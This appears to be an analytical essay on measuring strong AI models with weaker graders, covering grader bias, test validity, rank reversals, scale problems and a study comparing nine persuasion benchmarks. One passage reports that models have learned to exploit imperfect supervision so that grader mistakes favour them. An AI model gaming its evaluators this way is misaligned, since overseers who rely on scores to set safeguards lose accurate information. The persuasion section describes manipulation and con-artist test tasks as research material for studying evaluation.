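# Measuring a strong model with a weaker grader: whether the capability measured belongs to the model

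## Graders, scores and true performance

A capability evaluation is a test that estimates what an AI system can do, such as answering medical questions, repairing software or proving theorems. Developers use these tests to compare models and follow progress, and the results also help decide which systems need stronger safeguards. Each evaluation needs a grader to turn the model's answers into scores. The grader can be a person, another model, a test suite or an answer key. Until recently, the grader was usually more capable in the subject than the system being tested. With the strongest models of 2026, the grader is often less capable, and different graders can then give the same answers quite different scores. Readers therefore have to ask how much a score depends on the model and how much on the grader.

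### The parts of an evaluation

Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, uses the word "task" for one test, which specifies what the model receives and what counts as success. A trial is one try at the task, and evaluators run several because a model's output varies from run to run. The grader scores some aspect of each trial, and a suite is a collection of tasks that measure a particular capability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) defines a benchmark as a set of tasks together with a protocol for evaluating the answers. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) pairs the term "grader" with "candidate model", the model whose capability the evaluation measures.

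The last step combines many verdicts into one number. Usually this is the share of answers that the grader accepts, so 410 accepted answers out of 500 make a score of 82%. Evaluators of agents (models that work through many steps with tools) sometimes prefer other totals, such as the chance that an agent succeeds in all of three trials, or in at least one of them. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials at a task, these are about 42% and 98%. Errors in the verdicts affect all of these figures.

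*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on model graders that carry out explicit checks, writes the simpler kind of language-model grader as a function:

$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context that comes with it (the question, the marking instructions and perhaps a reference answer), and ŷ is the verdict. The same notation works when the grader J is a person or a test suite. The formula does not include the correct verdict. ŷ depends on J as well as x, so a different grader may return a different ŷ for the same x and C.

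### Kinds of grader

Human experts are the standard against which evaluators check other graders, but they are slow and expensive. Non-experts cost less. Some are paid crowdworkers, and others are members of the public who compare two answers and pick the one they prefer, as on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that such votes are a problematic way to settle questions of fact, because a person who asks a chatbot a mathematics question because they don't know the answer is poorly equipped to choose between two answers to it.

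Language models, called judges or autograders in this role, now do much of the grading that people used to do. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes a typical set-up in Inspect, the evaluation software published by the UK's AI Security Institute. Inspect fills in a template with the original question, the candidate model's answer and a criterion, for example that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France. The template instructs the grading model to reason about the answer and end with the letter C for correct or I for incorrect. Inspect then uses a short search pattern to extract the last such letter, and computes the accuracy from the letters. The evaluator may choose any model as grader, or a panel of models that decides by majority. If the evaluator names no grader, the candidate model grades itself.

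A test suite is a program that runs the candidate's work and checks what it does. For a function that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, one test might input 15 and 20 and require 5. Similarly, a computer can check each step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean. Graders of this type are fast and always return the same verdict for the same work.

An answer key records experts' judgement of the right answers in advance, including any mistakes they made, so the evaluator only has to compare the model's answers with the key. Both keys and tests fail to credit good answers that their writers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that on a flight-booking problem in a benchmark for customer-service agents, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark recorded a failure, although by Anthropic's account the model's solution served the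 customer better than the expected one.

### True score and grader score

Suppose a candidate model answers ten mathematics problems, and two graders mark its answers. One grader is perfect. The other is weak. It does not recognize the method the model used in answers 5 and 6, and it misses a mistake deep in answer 7.

| Answer | Perfect grader | Weak grader | Same verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts | accepts | yes |
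| 2 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 3 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 4 | accepts | accepts | yes |
| 5 | accepts | rejects | no |
| 6 | accepts | rejects | no |
| 7 | rejects | accepts | no |
| 8 | rejects | rejects | yes |
| 9 | rejects | rejects | yes |
| 10 | rejects | rejects | yes |
| **Total** | **6 accepted** | **5 accepted** | **7 the same** |

The **true score** is the share of answers that are correct or, where correctness is not simply a matter of fact, the share that an agreed best standard would accept. Here it is 60%. The **grader score** is the share that a particular grader accepts, which is 50% for the weak grader. **Grader bias** is the grader score minus the true score for one candidate model and one grader, which here is 50 − 60 = −10 percentage points. The **agreement rate** is the share of answers on which the grader's verdict matches the true verdict, here 70%. In *Limits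 to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) set up the problem in the same terms, with a costly true verdict and a cheap substitute for each answer. They note that the substitute could come from either crowdworkers or a model.

Bias and agreement measure different things, as the table shows. If the weak grader had also accepted answer 8, its score would have risen to 60%, which is the true score. Its bias would then be zero, although it would be wrong on four answers out of ten instead of three. Wrong acceptances offset wrong rejections in the score, but both lower the agreement rate. Bias can also change while agreement stays the same. A grader that rejected answers 4, 5 and 6 and made no other mistake would still have an agreement rate of 70%, but it would report a score of 30%.

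**Grader strength** is how accurately a grader tells correct answers from incorrect ones on a given task. Describing it requires two numbers, the true-positive rate (the share of correct answers the grader accepts) and the false-positive rate (the share of incorrect answers it accepts). *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds its method on these two rates. For the weak grader above, they are 4 out of 6 (67%) and 1 out of 4 (25%). A perfect grader has rates of 100% and 0%. A grader that accepts everything has rates of 100% and 100%, and it has no strength because its verdicts carry no information about whether an answer is correct.

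That last grader is also as lenient as a grader can be. Leniency is the tendency to give high scores to every candidate model alike. It is a different property from strength, and neither follows from the grader's general capability. *CyclicJudge* (2026), a study of bias in model graders, found that strictness did not track capability. A model that reasons well also does not necessarily mark reasoning well. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) reports a marking task on which GPT 5 gave full marks to 48.4% of a set of flawed solutions, while DeepSeek R1, an older model, did so for 46.3%. A grader's strength also depends on the task. A mathematician may be a very strong grader of algebra and a poor one of topology, and a single average over both would hide the difference.

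### Why graders fall behind

Outside worked examples, a perfect grader's scores are usually missing. This hardly matters for easy material, because a competent person can supply them. Huyen observes that most people can tell when a first-grader's sum is wrong, but few can do the same for doctoral-level mathematics. The scores therefore get harder to supply as the candidate model gets more capable.

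In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an evaluator in 1970 who asks grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The method would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because grandmasters do not always approve the winning move. Ten years later, when every engine was better than the best humans, the ratings would have been meaningless. A grader weaker than the engine marks superior moves as blunders. Chess programs can be compared by having them play each other, but a medical treatment plan cannot be tested against a rival plan in the same patient. Manheim worries that doctors would simply reject better-than-human suggestions as bad ones.

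A benchmark is saturated when several models score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Evaluators respond with harder tasks, which have fewer qualified graders. OpenAI widened its mathematical evaluations because of saturation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

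If a good grader has to be a stronger model than the candidate, the strongest model has no eligible grader. Dorner and colleagues make the same point about new releases, each of which is probably better than its judge in some respects. Many companies also choose a weaker grader because it is cheaper to run. Qiu, Carroll and Allen note in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* that models have learned to exploit evaluation schemes that rely on imperfect supervision. When a candidate does this, the grader's mistakes will tend to favour it.

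Judging is often easier than doing. Many people who could never write a good song can recognize one, and a less capable model could likewise be a strong grader on some tasks. But judging does not seem to be easier on every task. To check a fluent summary of a book, for example, the grader may have to read the book. This is why grader strength is defined by accuracy on the task at hand, not general ability. Whether a less capable grader is also a weak one has to be checked case by case.

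Two episodes in mathematics from 2026 show the problem. The first was a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that eleven people took ten lemmas (intermediate results) from papers they had written but not released and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI used an internal model on all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company at first thought its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. The assessment changed because the grading improved, while the proof stayed the same.

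The second came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had given about 4,000 problems. Graders of very unequal strength, including Lean and human experts, have since been checking them. About 42% of the main results have a machine-checkable version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Human experts will probably need months or years to check the major claims, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI made the first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts over a sign error and revising fourteen more.

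Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model already open to the public, labelled at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination" when the writer asked it about the papers. The writer's senior colleague read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Neither reaction settles whether the mathematics is right. The released model may have caught a real error or failed to follow a correct argument, and its verdict alone doesn't show which.

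### What the measurement leaves open

Weak-to-strong evaluation means measuring a candidate model with a grader that is less able at the task. Weak-to-strong generalization instead concerns training, and occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms that supervisor.

The difficulty with weak-to-strong evaluation is grader-relativity, the dependence of a measured capability on which grader measured it when the model and its answers stay fixed. In the table of ten answers it amounts to ten percentage points. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, warns that a model's apparent competence can swing dramatically with the choice of evaluator. Three questions follow for anyone who has to rely on such a score:

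- Is the measured capability the model's own, or does it exist only in relation to a particular grader?
- How much of the grader's weakness enters the result, and does it shift every candidate model equally or change their order?
- How can an evaluator test whether a result would survive a stronger grader, including when no stronger grader is yet available?

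## When a score counts as a property of the model

Take the ten mathematics answers again. The perfect grader's score for them is 60% and the weak grader's is 50%, although the model is the same in both cases. A sceptic can build a short argument on this:

1. While the model and the task stay the same, any property of the model stays the same.
2. The score changes with the grader, even when the model, the task and the answers stay the same.
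3. So the score does not report a property of the model.

The degree to which Premise 2 is true varies greatly across tasks. Two careful people checking the same sums will reach the same score, and so will two copies of Lean. The argument does not apply where graders agree. It has much more force for long proofs and treatment plans, so how widely it applies is an empirical question.

Premise 1 depends on what counts as a property. A woman can stop being the tallest person in the room because someone taller walks in, even though she hasn't changed. "Gets 50% from this grader" looks similar, but it describes a stable property if the grader is specified. A model that would satisfy a particular grader half the time has that property regardless of which other graders exist. The property is real, but most evaluators want to know about a different one. Premise 1 seems right for capabilities such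 as proving a theorem, which can be defined without reference to anyone's reaction. For a few capabilities, most clearly persuasion, someone's reaction may be part of the definition.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, which show only that the score and the property are not the same thing. A reading depends on the instrument as well as on the thing measured, so a change in the reading does not show that the thing measured is unreal. If two thermometers read 37.0 and 38.5 degrees for one patient, at least one is off, but the patient still has a temperature.

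The sceptic can reasonably reply that thermometers can be checked independently, because anyone can put both in melting ice and see which one reads zero. There is no such check for a proof that nobody can follow. A second grader only adds another verdict, and calling that grader stronger assumes what is in dispute. The sceptic can therefore replace the original conclusion with a more modest one, that nobody is entitled to treat a score as the model's capability without a reason to trust one grader over another. This claim is much harder to dismiss. Answering it requires an account of what a capability is and a way to connect a grader's verdicts to it.

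### Capability as a disposition to succeed

A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if something hit it. Philosophers call this kind of property a disposition, and Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* that capabilities are dispositions too. A model's mathematical capability is what it would do with problems of varying difficulty, including problems nobody has given it, while a benchmark score records how it did on one sample.

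In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) analyse a capability as a disposition: a model can do something just when it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They illustrate this with an invented man, Kevin, who claims he can tell Ming vases from forgeries. The analysis requires reliable success because one correct call could be luck. They make the same point with an imaginary model that picks every word at random, which can do almost nothing even though it has some chance of answering any question perfectly.

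The condition about trying deals with subtler cases. Kevin might fail because the room is dark, which would not show that he lacks the skill. He might also succeed for the wrong reason, either because he has memorized these vases or because he sorts vases by their condition and the forgeries happen to be the shabby ones. Similarly, a model instructed to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without doing the addition.

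Harding and Sharadin count a model's output as an attempt at a task if aiming at the task best explains the output. They do not assume that the model has intentions, and they offer a behavioural test for attempts. If the model is adding when asked "what is 23 + 34", its output should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of background conditions, such as different prompts, and discards the outputs that fail the test. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

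This test of trying is attractive when graders are weak because the evaluator only has to compare the model's outputs with one another, not judge whether they are correct. The comparison is easy for sums but harder for proofs, where someone has to decide whether two differently worded arguments are the same. Harding and Sharadin concede that for tasks such as translation, every change to the input may matter.

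A claim about a model's capability has definite content only after the evaluator has chosen the questions and defined success on each. The grader's verdict is an opinion about whether an answer meets that definition, not part of the definition. For example, if success means writing a valid proof, the model's disposition to succeed does not depend on who grades its proofs.

Graders can disagree about what a task requires or about whether an answer meets the requirements. Harding and Sharadin mention a finding by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4 appeared to get worse at a coding task between updates. The model had changed how it formatted its code, and the success condition was too brittle to handle the change. A user who needs code that runs exactly as pasted and a user who only cares about the program's logic want to know about different capabilities, so a score that counts formatting and one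 that ignores it can both be accurate. That kind of disagreement calls for a clearer statement of the task. But if two graders are both trying to accept valid proofs and disagree about one, they cannot both be right, and a better grader is needed.

Some definitions blur this distinction. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring capabilities between models, defines a capability ψ as a measurable behaviour together with a metric m. A model M has the capability if its average result stays significantly above a baseline τ:

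$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q,\; p \sim P_M}\left[\, m_\psi(M; q, p) \,\right] \geq \tau$$

Here q is a question drawn from a set Q, and p is a prompt drawn from the set P of prompts that suit the model. The result must also hold under small changes of wording. This definition is precise and easy to apply, but it depends on what m means. If m means "the grader accepts", each grader defines its own capability and measures it perfectly. Graders that disagreed would be measuring different capabilities, and none of them could be wrong. That answers the sceptic, but it defeats the purpose of the evaluation, which was to find out whether the proofs were valid. It seems better to let m stand for success itself and to treat the grader as a fallible way of estimating it.

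*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) makes more allowance for this kind of error. It defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar questions, and warns that a single failure may come from ambiguous wording or from software that misreads the answer.

Voudouris and colleagues want more than an average. They write the disposition as a probability:

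$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here v is the behaviour of interest, such as a correct answer, π stands for features of the task that make it harder, such as the number of digits in a multiplication, and θ stands for whatever inside the system affects the outcome. The evaluator holds the system fixed, varies π and maps how the probability of v changes. The evaluator doesn't need to know how the model works inside, just as you can find the force at which a glass breaks without a theory of glass.

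Grading usually gets harder as the task does, so a weak grader can make a model's scores fall even when its capability doesn't. Suppose a model gets 90% of proofs right, whether they are short or long. Its grader never accepts a wrong proof, but it recognizes 95% of the correct short proofs and only 60% of the correct long ones. The model would then score 85.5% on short proofs and 54% on long ones. Varying the difficulty therefore shows how the model's capability changes only if the evaluator also knows how the grader's accuracy changes.

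### Validity as causation

Whether a grader's scores measure this disposition is a question of test validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. They contrast this with a tradition in psychology that explained validity through correlation and the meaning of theoretical terms.

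A grader's scores can correlate with correctness without measuring it. If a grader accepts every answer longer than 200 words, and good models tend to write long answers, its scores will correlate with correctness across models, perhaps strongly. But correctness plays no part in the verdicts, so the grader isn't measuring it, and the correlation will collapse once a developer trains a model to be brief or to pad its answers.

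Evaluators can test whether a proof's correctness causes the grader's verdict by changing the proof. They can break a single step of a correct proof and see whether the verdict changes, then rewrite a proof in another style without altering the argument and see whether the verdict stays the same. This is close to Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is really adding, but applied to the grader. Lean should pass both tests. A model that grades by general impression may well fail the first, and an impatient human grader might too.

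This test is fairly easy to pass. The weak grader from the worked example accepts 67% of correct answers and 25% of incorrect ones. If correctness causes this difference, the grader is valid in this sense, even though its score is ten points too low. On the realist account, validity depends on whether a grader measures the right thing, not on how well it does so. This helps answer the original sceptical argument, because two graders can both be valid for the same capability and still give different scores.

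Either condition can fail. "Mathematical capability" may be an average of several skills rather than a single attribute, in which case the evaluator should consider each skill separately. The causal link may also hold over only part of the range, so a check on easy material doesn't settle whether it holds on hard material.

Many testing theorists apply validity to the conclusions people draw from a score rather than to the test itself. On their view, "this grader accepted 82% of the answers" can be a sound claim even when "this model can do mathematics" is unsupported. This distinction is useful to readers of evaluations, but it doesn't replace the realist's question, because the claim about the model is sound only if the grader's verdicts depend on the mathematics.

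Borsboom and colleagues state what has to be true, but not how to find out whether it is. An evaluator can get evidence by breaking one step of a correct proof, but this requires a proof already known to be correct. On tasks where nobody has one, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is agreement between graders.

### When agreement between graders is evidence

Agreement between measurements is easy to get and is often weak evidence of validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959) explained in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that agreement between two very similar methods shows reliability, meaning that the measurement repeats. Agreement is evidence of validity to the extent that the methods differ, because different methods are less likely to make the same mistakes.

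Agreement between two graders is stronger evidence that a verdict is right when their errors are independent. Suppose each grader gives the wrong verdict on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of answers and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%, and where they agree they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If their errors are identical, perhaps because both are versions of one model, they agree on every answer but are still right only 80% of the time, so the second grader adds no information.

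Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to detect shared errors. The researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and lays out all the correlations in a table. Scores for one trait by different methods should correlate clearly, and more strongly with each other than with scores for other traits, even those obtained by the same method. If scores for different traits obtained by the same method correlate more strongly, the method itself is producing much of the pattern.

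Campbell and Fiske found that psychological measures usually did badly. In data published by Kelley and Krey in 1934, schoolchildren rated one another for courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Correlations between the two methods for the same trait ranged from 0.10 to 0.16, while correlations between different traits within the children's ratings ranged from 0.63 to 0.78. A child rated as courteous was very likely to be rated as honest too, and neither rating had much to do with the word-association test. They also discussed a study by Chi in which each rater could count as a separate method. Different raters' ratings of the same trait generally correlated no more strongly than one rater's ratings of different traits.

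The same table works for AI evaluation, with capabilities as traits and graders as methods. Suppose three graders score twenty models on algebra and on chemistry. If the first grader's algebra scores correlate more strongly with its own chemistry scores than with the other graders' algebra scores, it may be responding to something common to a model's answers in both subjects, such as a fluent style. The test is harder to pass here than it was for schoolchildren, because models that are good at one academic subject tend to be good at others. Some correlation between subjects is therefore real, and an evaluator has to check whether it is higher when one grader scores both subjects than when different graders score them.

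Whether something counts as method or trait depends on the question. Campbell and Fiske noted that a habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance to one tester and the object of study for another. Similarly, clear writing is a distraction when the goal is to measure mathematics but central when the goal is to measure teaching. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to modernize their framework, lists ambiguous distinctions between trait and method among the problems that still limit its use.

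Independence is the harder problem for weak-to-strong evaluation. Campbell and Fiske treat it as a matter of degree, and graders who are all weaker than the candidate model can err together because none of them can follow the argument. Three mathematicians from different countries may reject the same correct proof because it uses a technique that no human has seen before. Graders that work in different ways, such as a person who reads for the idea and a program that checks each formal step, give better evidence than a larger number of similar graders. Using such graders only partly meets the sceptic's demand for a reason to trust a reading, and how far it does so varies by task.

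### Three degrees of grader-relativity

People use scores to say how good a model is, how far it is ahead of another, or which of the two is better. Changing the grader can invalidate some of these claims but not others. The table gives invented scores for three models, each graded on 100 answers.

| Model | True score | Equal shift | Smaller gaps | Changed order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
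| B | 70% | 60% | 65% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

With an equal shift, every model loses ten points. This would happen if an answer key were wrong on ten questions that all three models answered correctly. The models' order and the gaps between them stay the same, but their scores are too low, so any decision that depends on a fixed threshold becomes unreliable. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model scoring above 75%, model A's lowered score would exempt it.

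Smaller gaps are the normal result of a grader that makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. Write t for the true score, a for the grader's true-positive rate and b for its false-positive rate. The expected score is:

$$s = a\,t + b\,(1 - t) = b + (a - b)\,t$$

The numbers in the table come from a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, which give s = 0.3 + 0.5t, so each ten-point gap in t becomes a five-point gap in s. The models keep their order, but the scores no longer show that A is ten points ahead of B. The smaller gap is also harder to tell from chance, and an evaluator needs roughly four times as many answers to detect it.

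The gaps between scores stay the same only if a − b equals 1, which requires a perfect grader. A grader with constant error rates therefore cannot shift every score by the same amount, even if people would describe it simply as strict or lenient. It cannot widen the gaps either; they can grow only if the error rates differ between models. If the grader penalizes clumsy writing and rejects none of A's correct answers, a tenth of B's and a fifth of C's, the scores are 80%, 63% and 48%, and A's lead over B grows from 10 points to 17.

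As long as the grader is more likely to accept correct answers than incorrect ones, a change in the models' order also requires error rates that differ between models. In the last column, the grader's only mistakes are rejecting 25 of A's correct answers because they use a method it does not know, and A, the best model, comes last. These scores no longer support even the claim that A is better than C, although the grader was right about 275 of the 300 answers. Such rank reversals are the most damaging form of grader-relativity, and a weak-to-strong evaluation is especially prone to them because the strongest model is the most likely to use methods the grader does not know.

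Scores can rank models correctly even when they are wrong about the level of a capability, so the sceptic's conclusion is too broad. The scores alone give little evidence of which model is more capable only when the ranking changes too.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

The dispute over "emergent" abilities is a useful comparison. Researchers had reported that some abilities were absent in smaller language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the metric used for scoring.

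To see their reasoning, suppose an answer consists of ten tokens (the units of text a model produces) and the metric gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p to the power of ten. As p rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 90%. The score stays near zero and then climbs sharply, even though the chance of a correct token improves steadily. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with a metric that gave partial credit, they found smooth improvement instead of sudden jumps. They also produced apparent emergence in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

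One reply is that the harsh metric is sometimes the right one. A telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, so the jump is real to someone who needs telephone numbers. Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang gave a different reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They plotted performance against the model's training loss (its average error in predicting text) instead of its size. On some tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with continuous metrics. The choice of metric therefore explains some sudden abilities, but probably not all.

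The case resembles grader-relativity because the answers stay fixed and a striking finding disappears when the scoring changes, but the problem is milder. Both metrics accurately compare the models' answers with the correct ones. They only summarize the results differently, and anyone who has the answers can compute both. A weak grader misjudges some answers, and no choice of metric can correct those errors. The claim that disappeared in 2023 was also about the shape of progress, and the larger models were still better at arithmetic under either metric.

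### Whether capability has a scale

Even a perfect grader would leave a more general doubt about gaps and rates of progress, because capability has no good interval scale. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be silly to call her 50% better. A score gives the right order if it rises with the underlying capability, but the size of a gap is meaningful only if the score rises in strict proportion to that capability, and nobody has shown that any AI measure does.

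More elaborate measures have the same problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number, using an assumed S-shaped curve to turn scores into units of capability. Other curves would fit the data about as well and give different units. Rasch measurement, which psychologists use to place people and questions on a common scale, does better on this point, but its scale measures the odds of answering the questions correctly, not ability in the subject at large.

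The time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI agents, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in a natural unit, human working time. METR estimated 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, this update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. But the update is only about 1.3 doublings, while going from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5 took about eight. The data don't show whether minutes or doublings are the right measure of capability.

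This argument seems right about capability in general. The most direct reply is that evaluators often don't need the general notion. A true score of 80% on a stated set of tasks means that four answers in five are correct, and raising it to 90% halves the number of errors to clean up. These quantities are real even if nobody can convert them into amounts of capability, so a grader that shrinks the gap from ten points to five has miscounted the correct answers.

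Another answer is to express capability in terms of the task. Voudouris and colleagues suggest identifying the level of difficulty at which a model's chance of success drops below a chosen threshold, for instance the number of digits at which its multiplication fails. This result has a definite meaning and lets people compare models and make predictions about tasks they have not tried, even though the step from four digits to five need not equal the step from nine to ten.

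The history of thermometry offers another reply. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed about the size of a degree, and scientists settled what temperature was only by refining theory and measurement together over a long period. Voudouris and colleagues hope for similar progress in AI, though they admit that nobody yet knows which features of a mathematics problem make it hard for a language model. That progress may not come, because AI evaluation has few fixed points like the melting ice and boiling water used to calibrate thermometers, and even fewer when the graders are weaker than the models. Measurement may not require an interval scale either. Psychologists and political scientists do useful work with quantities they can rank, even if they can only roughly tell larger differences from smaller ones.

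None of this justifies using a grader that changes the order of the models. Models can be ranked even when the scale is in doubt, so an evaluator who gives up on measuring the size of a gap still needs a grader whose mistakes do not favour one model over another.

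## Persuasion, a capability defined by its audience

A proof can be wrong even if it convinces every mathematician, but an appeal for money that convinces everyone who hears it has succeeded, because its purpose was to convince them.

A capability is relational if an audience's reaction defines success at it. Persuading, amusing and reassuring people are relational capabilities. Proving theorems and repairing software are not, because whether a proof is valid or a repair works doesn't depend on what the grader thinks. Some tasks, such as teaching, are partly relational, because what the teacher says has to be true and the pupil has to understand it.

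A mathematician who rejects a valid proof has made a mistake, which adds grader bias to the score, but a voter who keeps her opinion after listening to a model hasn't misjudged whether it persuaded her. If the model changes the minds of 30% of one audience and 10% of another, both figures can be right, because there is no persuasiveness independent of audience for them to estimate. Persuasiveness can still be real, despite what the sceptical argument might suggest, but any claim about it has to specify the audience.

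Evaluators can still go wrong in two ways. They can misrecord the reaction, for instance when a participant politely claims to have changed her mind when she hasn't. They can also measure one audience and draw conclusions about another. The second mistake is easy to make with AI systems, because evaluators often use a language model as the listener instead of a person.

### Nine evaluations of the same models

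*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) applies nine published automated evaluations to the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. It defines persuasion to include both rational persuasion, which openly engages the listener's reasoning, and manipulation, which covertly exploits it.

| Evaluation | The model's task | What produces the score |
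|---|---|---|
| Reduce Meat | Talk a simulated person into eating less meat | The listener's answers about its intentions |
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a social or political claim | The listener's rating of its own support, before and after |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | The listener's answer to the question |
| Mislead Debate | Defend a wrong answer in a debate among three models | The other two models' answers, compared with the wrong option from a dataset |
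| MakeMePay | Play a con artist who asks for money | A rule that reads the amount given |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret word | A rule that finds the word, and a judge that decides whether the listener noticed |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into something harmless | A model judge's rating of the attempt |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | A model judge's comparison with a text by GPT-4 |
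| Rewrite Text | Make a human text more persuasive | A model trained on people's comparisons of texts |

GPT-4.1 mini played every simulated listener, and GPT-4o was the judge in evaluations that needed one. In the last three rows, the score is a grader's estimate of how persuasive the text or the attempt is, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone gives in. Like any grader's estimate, it can be wrong.

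The scores come in different units, so Dementaviciute and colleagues compared how each evaluation ranked the models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Mislead Debate gave unstable results, partly because of a limit on message length, and they left it out of the main analysis. The average correlation between the other eight evaluations was 0.25. Across all nine, seven different models came first, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two evaluations and last on another.

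Random noise also lowers correlations, so they corrected for it. If two evaluations have reliabilities r₁ and r₂ (how well each agrees with itself when the evaluator splits its items in half) and an observed correlation ρ, the estimated correlation without noise is:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{r_1 r_2}}$$

The eight reliabilities lay between 0.82 and 0.99, so the correction raised the average only to 0.29. Fifteen models are too few to estimate the average precisely, but even the top of its uncertainty range, 0.50, is below 0.7, a common standard for two tests of the same attribute.

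Some of the disagreement comes from refusals. Each evaluation instructs the model to persuade, and a refusal scores zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely directly refused the False Claim task, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. If a capability is what a model reliably achieves when it tries, as Harding and Sharadin hold, the 91% is closer to the capability, although the model may have complied mainly on easier questions. The score with refusals included is needed to know how the released model behaves. Leaving out direct refusals and empty answers raised the average correlation to 0.34, so most of the disagreement has other causes.

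The type of task may be one of them. Agreement was 0.56 among the five evaluations of rational persuasion but only 0.03 among the three reliable evaluations of manipulation. This difference was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for having tried eighteen ways of grouping the evaluations. Part of the agreement may reflect general capability rather than persuasion. The Subjective Opinion ranking correlated at 0.90 with a score for general capability, and controlling for general capability lowered the average agreement from 0.25 to 0.15.

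Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score is informative about its own setting but is weak evidence of how persuasive a model is across tasks. That seems right for these evaluations, although they ran adapted versions rather than the originals. The scores also depend on more than the audience. One model played all the listeners, so the disagreement between evaluations must come largely from differences in their tasks and scoring.

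The Reduce Meat evaluation used two simulated people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the two resulting model rankings correlated at −0.30. Each model had only 40 conversations with each person, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. When Dementaviciute and colleagues replaced the listener with a Claude model on two other evaluations, the new rankings correlated with the old at 0.77 and 0.83.

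The evaluations agreed least about the strongest models. Among the five most advanced, which the researchers accessed through the developers' servers, the average correlation between evaluations was 0.00. An estimate from five models is noisy, but a weak listener could also produce this result, because a listener that yields to any competent argument can't distinguish a good persuader from a better one. In Benign Request, the listener accepted almost everything until the researchers instructed it to resist.

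### People as the audience

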